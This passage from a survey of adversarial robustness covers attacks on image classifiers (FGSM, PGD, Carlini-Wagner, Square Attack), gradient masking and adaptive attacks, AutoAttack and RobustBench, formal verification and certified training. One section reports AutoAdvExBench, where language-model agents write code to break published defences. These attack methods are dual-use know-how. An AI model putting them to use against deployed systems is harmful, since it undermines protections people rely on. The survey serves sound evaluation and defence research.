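| 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |

At ε = 0.1, the bound is on average higher than the largest margin of any digit in the data set, so the global guarantee typically covers none of them. Many of those digits may still be locally robust. One meaningless image with a large margin and a nearby adversarial example is enough to raise the bound for the whole class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their condition includes noise, but say that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs.

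The same experiments show that a search around known images can miss vulnerable inputs. For the largest network at ε = 0.05, a search around 70,000 images from the data set found changeable labels only up to a margin of 12%, less than half the true maximum of 25%. Shifting an image by one to three pixels in each direction could change labels with margins up to 99% of the maximum. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small shifts and rotations counterintuitive, because people can't perceive such changes.

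### Verifying larger networks

Global robustness is hard to verify because it concerns pairs of inputs. If a verifier computes the range of possible outputs for each input separately, it loses track of how close the two inputs are and greatly overestimates how much their outputs can differ.

Athavale and colleagues therefore track the difference directly. Suppose that an input value can be anything from 0 to 1 and that ε = 0.1. They write the value in the two copies as

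x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t′

where s, t and t′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared term in s keeps the two values close, while t and t′ let them differ by up to 0.1. Both can still take any value from 0 to 1. Their tool, TwoSafe, passes both expressions and their difference through the network layer by layer. It replaces each ReLU that may be on or off with a linear approximation and an error term. Athavale and colleagues checked their main soundness results with Isabelle, a proof assistant.

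TwoSafe handled networks with 500 ReLUs, and deeper ones with six layers of 50, on inputs of up to 561 numbers. The previous tool for this kind of confidence condition handled 15 ReLUs. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons for related properties, so the limit of tens of neurons that Athavale and colleagues give for earlier global verifiers in general is too low for those properties. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) takes another approach to pairs of inputs, splitting a hard problem into easier cases. These networks are still tiny compared with the image models in use.

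### Bounding the change in the scores

Katz and colleagues proposed an earlier condition in 2017, in their work on the verifier Reluplex. It applies standard robustness to the whole domain, so the scores of any two inputs within ε of each other may differ by at most δ. Non-constant networks can meet this condition because small changes in the scores may add up along a chain of inputs. The small network meets it for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

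Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object that a small difference in scores can still change the predicted class. This can happen near a decision boundary, but not where one class's score leads the others by more than 2δ. The objection does not apply to controllers, which have no classes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* that the best algorithm for certifying global robustness at the time could handle at most several thousand neurons. They moved the computation to graphics processors and made the resulting bound differentiable, so that training can reduce it.

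### Restricting the domain

The proof about constant classifiers assumes a connected domain. If all real pictures of dogs and cats formed two groups more than ε apart, a classifier could give each group its own label and meet the original condition on those pictures. Such a domain is hard to specify. Some researchers use a finite list of inputs, but Izza and Marques-Silva reply that nobody would need machine learning if all the inputs were known in advance.

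Other researchers assume a probability distribution over inputs and estimate the probability that a random input is robust. Izza and Marques-Silva object that researchers have to infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of the domain, and that an improbable input can still occur. The second objection matters particularly for security, because an attacker can choose unusual inputs.

Explicit constraints avoid this problem when the inputs are few and well understood. An engineer can state the possible ranges of a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and exclude impossible combinations, but nobody has a comparable description of all natural photographs.

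### Does the impossibility result refute certificates?

Izza and Marques-Silva point out that every non-constant classifier on real-valued inputs has a point on the boundary between two classes where it is not locally robust for any positive ε. They conclude that reports of robust networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, are necessarily incorrect, and that nobody can certify the robustness of a non-constant classifier.

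One example is a classifier with one input, trained on five points. Its label changes at about 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. Testing only the training points would therefore show local robustness for every ε below 0.0054, even though the classifier is not robust at the boundary for any positive ε.

They also searched for pairs of nearby inputs with different labels in 13 binarized networks, whose internal values are restricted to a few levels, and found one for each network in under three minutes. In a shorter version from 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva tested five other networks. The solver found pairs for three of them at every ε they tried, down to 0.001, but ran out of time on the other two. Their theory already guarantees that such pairs exist, so although they present these results as confirmation of it, the experiments mainly measure how quickly a solver can find the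 pairs.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about local certificates does not follow. A certificate at 0.7 for ε = 0.005 means that every input from 0.695 to 0.705 has the same label, which is true even with a boundary at 0.6946. The competition results cover only chosen inputs, so the boundary does not make them wrong either. A boundary is also not a defect in itself, since the label has to change somewhere between a 7 and a 9.

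The argument against certification relies on a 2019 definition, under which a certifiably robust classifier allows a guarantee for "any input". Read literally, this definition excludes every non-constant classifier. Certified accuracy does not require a guarantee for every input, because it counts each test input without a certificate as a failure. The criticism is justified when a paper certifies a sample of inputs and then calls the model itself robust. Izza and Marques-Silva also softened their wording, from calling certification efforts "necessarily futile" in the 2023 version to saying that such efforts "can be ineffective" in the 2025 version.

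They acknowledge that abstention avoids the impossibility result, but say it replaces the problem of deciding whether a given model is robust with the problem of training a robust model. Abstention also addresses their objection to sampled test points, because a system that computes a certificate for each input as it arrives, and abstains when it finds none, can establish that each answer it gives is stable without extrapolating from a test set.

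## Measuring robustness by attack

An attack can't try every member of the perturbation set, so it needs a number that shows whether the search is getting closer to an error. Most attacks use the margin or the loss L, which is high when the true label y gets a low score. In its usual form, the attacker's problem is

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

where f gives the scores and x + δ must be a valid input. Attacks usually settle for a good candidate instead of an exact solution. Anyone can check a success by measuring the change and running the model on the altered input. A failure has no such check.

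### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the input increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient once:

**x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))**

Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards otherwise. For a linear model under an ℓ∞ limit, this is exactly the worst case.

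The small network from the earlier sections, m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gives class A at (1, 0.5), where its robust radius is exactly 0.5. Both ReLUs are active there, so m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the gradient of m is (0, 2). One gradient step to lower m with ε = 0.51 leaves x₁ unchanged and reduces x₂ by 0.51, giving (1, −0.01). At that point m = ReLU(0.99) − ReLU(1.01) = −0.02 and the label is B. This adversarial example proves that the radius is at most 0.51. With ε = 0.49, the step ends at (1, 0.01), where m = 0.02 and the label is still A. The earlier hand calculation shows that no adversarial example exists within that limit, which the failed step alone doesn't establish.

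In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many short steps:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
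4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any coordinate that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the label.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a coordinate can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps can adjust it as the gradient changes. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points and keep the best result. For a controller, the same search can maximise the change in the action. Adversarial training, the most successful family of practical defences, runs a short version of PGD during training and fits the model to the resulting images.

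### The smallest successful change

PGD fixes ε and looks for a high loss. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, also from 2017, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. In a simplified ℓ2 version that accepts any wrong label, it minimises

**‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin at x + δ, 0)**

The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once another class scores at least as high as the original class. An optimiser minimises the sum for a fixed c, and an outer loop searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

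At (1, 0.5) in the small network, lowering x₂ by d makes the attack's objective d² + c(1 − 2d) for d below 0.5. The objective is lowest at d = c, so a trial with c = 0.3 stops at (1, 0.2), which is still in class A. With c = 0.5 or more, the optimiser reaches (1, 0), which is in class B. The attack therefore returns a distance of 0.5, the exact radius.

In a real network, an optimiser searching for the smallest adversarial perturbation can get stuck at a worse solution and return too large a distance. One run per image yields a whole robustness curve, while PGD needs a new run for every ε.

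### Search without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients may still be able to send inputs and read the model's scores. The simplest method makes a random change to the input and keeps it only if the loss rises. Square Attack (2020) applies this method to square patches of the image, shifting their colours to the edge of the allowed range. These searches generally do worse than gradient attacks when the gradients are informative, but they are valuable in robustness tests because they can succeed where the gradients are useless.

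### Gradient masking

The small network has a region where gradients are useless. At (−5, 0) both ReLUs are off, so m and its gradient are zero and the label is B. FGSM with ε = 3 leaves the input unchanged, and PGD started at that point never moves. Yet adding 3 to both coordinates gives (−2, 3), where m = 1 and the label is A. Random starts barely help, because only 1/72 of the allowed square belongs to class A, and everywhere else the gradient is either zero or leads back into the flat region. PGD would need about 50 random starts for an even chance of success, whereas a query-only search of the square's four corners finds (−2, 3) in at most four queries.

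Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues call it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). A defence can mask gradients in several ways without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding the inputs makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, adding randomness makes it noisy, and pushing the output scores to extremes makes the loss numerically flat.

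An adaptive attack works around the specific obstacle a defence creates. If a defence rounds its input, the attacker can run the rounding as usual but substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied such techniques to nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did. That year Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, most of which had come with adaptive tests. They chose the defences for their teaching value, so the result doesn't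 give a failure rate for the field, but it does show that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers can be too weak. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later turned out to be ineffective.

The defence that Zhang and colleagues examined shows how far a figure can fall. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them from several inner layers of a network, and combines the results with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers had reason to think that its gradients were informative, because an attack with no size limit drew recognisable features of the target class. Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and added one technique at a time:

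| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, the standard suite | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that uses a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |
| Best result per image from this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% |

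From the fourth row on, they computed the perturbations on the modified copy and then tested them on the intact defence. The 51-point drop in that row shows that CrossMax had been preventing the attack from finding existing adversarial examples. With only 100 images, the sampling error is several percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

A defence sometimes appears robust only because of a programming error. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the apparent robustness of SABRE, a defence accepted at a major security conference, to a bug in its evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced SABRE's accuracy under attack to 0%. SABRE's designers changed the defence twice in response, and each time Carlini defeated the new version by changing one more line.

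### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and two experts may attack the same defence differently. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore built AutoAttack (2020), a fixed suite that needs no tuning. It has four components, each of which runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use in training.
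2. Auto-PGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. It divides the margin by another difference between scores, so a defence can't flatten the loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences. They measured lower accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten points, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods. Models without robust training mostly fail under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. It therefore compares them using a gentler attack, but the resulting ranking reflects only their resistance to that attack.

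The leaderboard that goes with *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers run the test themselves and exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
- models with any randomness in their predictions;
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input.

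The defence with CrossMax is random, so it falls outside these rules. AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of models that meet them. For one listed model, the query-only Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, although an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one without it. AutoAttack reported 18.50% accuracy, which fell to 7.40% when the RobustBench maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. The software now raises a warning when a result looks unreliable, and the maintainers accept adaptive attacks from outsiders because they want the best known figure for each model.

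Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's entries as they stood in July 2026. The averages are over all listed models:

| Test set and limit | Models | Clean accuracy, average | Accuracy under AutoAttack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

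The best of the 98 models reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. It is an adversarially trained network with an added step that damps small variations in its internal features. None of the entries is newer than 2024. The lack of newer entries may reflect slower progress or fewer submissions to the leaderboard.

Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how much further a better attack could lower such figures. They propose a reference curve, the attack frontier, built from the smallest successful change that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. They score an attack by how close its own curve comes to this frontier. They also select combinations of attacks that approach the frontier with a limited number of passes through the model. With 4,000 passes, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, their ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack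 on 12 of 13 defences that they had not used to select it. In the ℓ∞ norm, their combinations did so on at most 10 of the 13.

The frontier reveals an error only if some attack in the pool avoids it. If masking defeats every attack, they may all look close to optimal. Variety in the pool still matters, because strong attacks often succeed on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two attacks that are allowed to change only a few pixels. Across a set of CIFAR-10 models, one attack broke 455 images that the other missed, but missed 263 that the other broke.

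### AI agents as attackers

Zhang and colleagues broke the CrossMax defence with existing techniques, and they describe such work as mainly applying known methods rigorously. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents, in this case language models that can write and run code, can break defences unaided. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 rewritten as clear exercises for a self-study course. The agent gets the code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. An attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

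In the final version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched it on the exercises, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises, whose code is tidy, is a poor predictor of success on untidy real code.

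In the March 2025 preprint, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one. It got 31 to run as a function from images to scores, obtained gradients for 22, and made the FGSM attack work on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. A defence may therefore survive because its code is old, even if its model isn't robust. A successful attack also doesn't establish that the original defence is weak, since the benchmark may run it in a simplified form or with poor settings.

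All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier. The public logs of attack attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is probably too low for agents available in late 2026. If agents can do this work reliably, adaptive attacks could become a routine part of testing a defence. In March 2025 an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

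### Planting weak points during training

Standard tests attack ordinary test images and report an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, proposes a test that plants likely weak points, called canaries, in the training data:

1. Train a reference model on the original data. For each training image, estimate the lowest margin an adversary could reach as the current margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This would be exact if the margin were linear in the input.
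2. Take the images with the lowest estimates, for example 1% of the training set, and change each label to the class that came second.
3. Train the defended model on the altered data.
4. Select the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label, and use PGD to look for a perturbation within ε that restores the true one.

A CIFAR-10 model trained with Madry and colleagues' adversarial method, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, learned the wrong label for 67% of the canaries. PGD restored the true label for 91% of these at the full limit and 61% at half the limit. PGD succeeded on 37% of the ordinary test images that the model classified correctly. Two other defences had similar accuracy under attack in the standard test, but PGD restored the true label for 64% of the learned canaries in one and 89% in the other.

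The 91% and the 37% describe different populations, so the difference between them doesn't measure the standard test's error. A canary is a training image with a deliberately false label, and the attack pushes the model back towards the answer that the rest of the data supports. For the defence TRADES, PGD changed 39% of ordinary images, restored 54% of randomly chosen canaries and restored 64% of those chosen for a low estimated margin. More than half of the gap between 39% and 64% therefore appears even with random canaries, which suggests that the false labels account for much of it. The audit also requires retraining, so it tests a training method rather than a finished model. It is most useful for comparing methods whose ordinary scores are close.

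### What an attack evaluation should report

A report of attack results must first give the full threat model: the norm, ε, the valid range of inputs and what the attacker knows. It must also give the number of test images and say which of them the attack success rate is calculated over. The audit's baseline model, for instance, had 84.22% clean accuracy, and PGD succeeded on 41.31% of the images the model had classified correctly. Its accuracy under attack was therefore 84.22% × (1 − 0.4131) = 49.43%. Treating 41.31% as a share of all test images would wrongly give 58.69%.

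An attack that stops searching too early can overstate a model's robustness, so a report should give the number of steps, restarts and queries. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from AutoAttack and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and the resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper discloses this and evaluates all its models the same way, so comparisons within it remain reasonable, but half a point can change a model's rank when its accuracy is compared with the leaderboard.

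A report should also describe every adaptive attack tried, including those that failed, and explain which part of the defence each was meant to get around. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues recommend using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks and checking that each has converged, meaning that more steps no longer help. Running AutoAttack alone meets only some of these recommendations. Publishing the model and code lets other people attack the defence, which matters because outsiders have broken many defences.

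Some sanity checks don't require a new attack. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) discusses a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An adversary with that limit can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%, which makes the reported figure impossible.

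Another check is whether an attack succeeds at least as often when more perturbations are allowed, since a larger perturbation set can't make the true worst case milder. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the sum of absolute changes to an image (the ℓ1 norm) and then also capped the change to each pixel value. On one ImageNet model, a version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with it. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search had missed some successful perturbations. A different attack reached 76% on the same model without the cap.

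Testers can also check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a model known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues used a method that creates such a model by retraining the last layer so that every test input has an adversarial example nearby. The attack used in the original evaluation of the CrossMax defence found these examples only 60% of the time, which showed that it was too weak before anyone had designed a better one.

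Attack code also needs scrutiny. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' attack ran in several stages and measured the perturbation limit at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to compare them with the original images and test them on the original defence.

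## Proving robustness by verification and bound propagation

When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. A verifier tries to settle the matter by reasoning about the whole perturbation set at once. If a classifier gives an input x the right label, the verifier's question is

**Does any allowed input x′ have a margin m(x′) of zero or less?**

A classifier is locally robust at x if no perturbation in the allowed set changes its prediction. A proof that the smallest margin over this set is above zero certifies robustness, even if the exact minimum remains unknown. With ten classes, a verifier usually compares the correct label with each of the other nine in turn.

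A verifier can certify the input, return an adversarial example or stop without an answer. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always certifies the input or returns an adversarial example. A program that always stops without an answer is sound and fast, but it is useless because it never certifies anything. Checking all 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 photograph would be sound and complete, but would never finish in practice.

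### Exact methods

A ReLU is linear when it is on (its output equals its input) and when it is off (its output is zero). Fixing which ReLUs are on therefore makes the whole network linear, and standard solvers can quickly find its minimum over a box of inputs. The difficulty is that n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations.

The small network from the earlier sections, m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has only two ReLUs. Around (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, x₁ runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8. The input of the first ReLU is at least 0.9, so this ReLU is always on. The input of the second runs from −0.1 to 1.1, which leaves two cases:

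- If the second ReLU is on, m = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If it is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so both are at least 0.7 and m = x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.4.

The exact minimum is 0.40, and the network is robust at this input.

Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, avoids going through all the cases by putting off the decision for each ReLU. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems:

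1. Treat the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, ignore the link between them, and find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
2. Look for a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, and correct one of the two values.
3. Repeat. If the same ReLU keeps going wrong, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.
4. Stop when every ReLU matches, which gives a counterexample, or when no case has a solution, which gives a proof.

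Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, such as a strong left turn. One property they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property covers a whole region of situations, but like local robustness, it is a condition on every input in a box.

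*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these checks originally took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. For the clause "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

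**1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)**

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up such terms for all the clauses counts how many of them hold, and further ReLUs can rule out fractional inputs. Asking whether the network's output can reach the total number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true. Verification in general is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether such formulas can be true. Individual cases can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

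Mixed-integer programming, which VHAGaR uses for global robustness, hands the same problem to a general solver. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. An on-off variable a and four inequalities describe the output h exactly:

**h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)**

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. ReLUs that stay on or stay off throughout the perturbation set need no such variable, so tight values of l and u greatly reduce the computation. In 2019, Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used this approach to determine the exact robust accuracy of a digit classifier. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, their solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others, so the upper and lower bounds on the network's robust accuracy are equal.

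### Interval bounds

Exact methods are too slow for most image networks, so verifiers also use quick calculations that give a lower bound on the margin. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which carries a range for every number through the network. If the inputs of a layer have centres c and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wx + b, then its outputs have

**centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r**

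where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

In the small network at ε = 0.3, the two sums range from 0.9 to 2.1 and from −0.1 to 1.1. After the ReLUs, the second range becomes 0 to 1.1. These ranges give a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 on the difference, so the calculation doesn't establish whether the network is robust.

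The bound is loose because it combines a first sum of 0.9, which occurs only when x₁ = 0.7, with a second sum of 1.1, which occurs only when x₁ = 1.3. Intervals record the range of each number but don't record that both sums depend on the same x₁.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence by bounding each number with a linear function of the inputs. For a ReLU that may be on or off, it uses two straight lines:

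**αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)**

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The slope α of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1.

CROWN, a widely used version from 2018, works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if a larger value would lower the margin, and with its lower line otherwise. It then replaces the ReLU inputs with the weighted sums that produce them from the previous layer. The result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the network's input. Setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range gives the lower value minimizes this bound over a box.

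In the small network, the second ReLU counts negatively, so it needs its upper line, (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Hence

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) ≈ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

This is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. The bound is positive, so it certifies the input. The remaining error comes from the upper line, which allows the second ReLU an output of 0.55 at that point when its real output is 0.5.

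Repeating the calculations for other values of ε gives the largest radius each method can certify at this input. The linear formula applies when ε ≥ 0.25. For smaller ε, both ReLUs are always on and the linear bound is exact.

| Method | Lower bound on m | Value at ε = 0.3 | Certifies every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 1.25 − 3ε | 0.35 | about 0.417 |
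| Exact | 1 − 2ε | 0.40 | 0.5 |

All three are sound, but intervals certify only half of the real radius.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

A verifier can tune the slope α of the lower line separately for each ReLU. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can look for the best slopes. Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that many existing verifiers belong to one family, in which each ReLU is replaced by the tightest convex region around its graph or by a looser one. However its slopes are tuned, no verifier in this family can give a tighter bound than the linear programme that uses the tightest region for every ReLU.

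Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve this programme for digit and CIFAR-10 networks. The optimal bounds did little to close the gap between the existing certificates and PGD, so better tuning of methods in this family could not have closed it.

In the small network, the ceiling at ε = 0.3 is 0.35, which the linear bound already reaches. Getting past it takes an inequality that looks beyond the single number x₁ − x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.2, the output of the second ReLU is at most x₁ − 0.2. Adding this fact gives

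m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − 0.2) = x₂ + 0.2 ≥ 0.4

which is the exact minimum. Extra inequalities of this kind are called cutting planes, and some of them link several ReLUs at once. They don't make a verifier complete by themselves, because a large network may need a huge number of them.

### Branch and bound

The other way past the ceiling is to split the problem. Branch and bound combines quick bounds with the case distinctions of the exact methods:

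1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. If not, run an attack. If it finds an error, the property is false.
3. Otherwise choose a ReLU that may be on or off, and create one subproblem for each case.
4. Bound each subproblem, discard those with a positive bound and split the rest again.

At ε = 0.45, the linear lower bound on m for the small network is 1.25 − 1.35 = −0.10, which is inconclusive because it is negative. Splitting on the second ReLU is enough to prove the network robust, because m is positive in both cases. If this ReLU is on, m = 2x₂ is at least 0.1, and if it is off, m = x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6.

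Verifiers usually split on ReLUs when the input has thousands of pixels, but halving the range of one input often works better for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. In the worst case, each split doubles the number of subproblems, but tight bounds let the verifier discard most of them early.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois and runs this procedure on GPUs. The α stands for the tunable slopes, and the β for multipliers that incorporate each case's condition, such as "this ReLU is on", into the linear bound. The verifier also uses cutting planes and, for smaller networks, can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

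### Certified training

Networks trained only for accuracy are hard to verify. Often an adversarial example exists, so there is no robustness to prove. Even when none exists, the bounds are usually too loose to prove robustness. Suppose every unit in a layer adds up 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The layer then multiplies the half-width of the intervals by 10, and three such layers multiply it by up to 1,000, so a change of 2/255 in each pixel can become a range of almost 8 on either side. The real outputs may vary far less, because most of the effects cancel. Wide ranges also leave more ReLUs undecided, which gives branch and bound more cases to split.

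Adversarial training removes many of the errors but does not solve this second problem. Melis and colleagues could not certify any of the images they tried on an adversarially trained digit classifier, as with their CIFAR-10 model, even though the digit classifier kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.1.

Certified training makes the bounds themselves part of the training objective. For each training image, it computes the worst margins that the intervals allow and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. An attack gives a loss that is too low and intervals give one that is too high:

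**loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ interval loss**

Training on the interval loss keeps the ranges narrow, but it restricts the weights so strongly that accuracy falls. Most recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around a point that PGD has found. Melis and colleagues keep the interval loss but replace the attack loss with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher on the clean ones.

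These mixtures are no longer upper bounds on the true loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how its weights were chosen. Surprisingly, loose interval bounds make better training objectives than the tighter linear bounds. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

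When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed because the verifier could no longer handle the networks. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rival method CC-Dist had higher accuracy than theirs under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%).

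### The best certified accuracies

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. The rows marked "retuned" come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which used an automated search for good training settings. Kaulen trained the competition networks with MTL-IBP and contributed them to VNN-COMP 2026.

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
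|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, competition network | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| SABR, retuned | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Intervals only, retuned | 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
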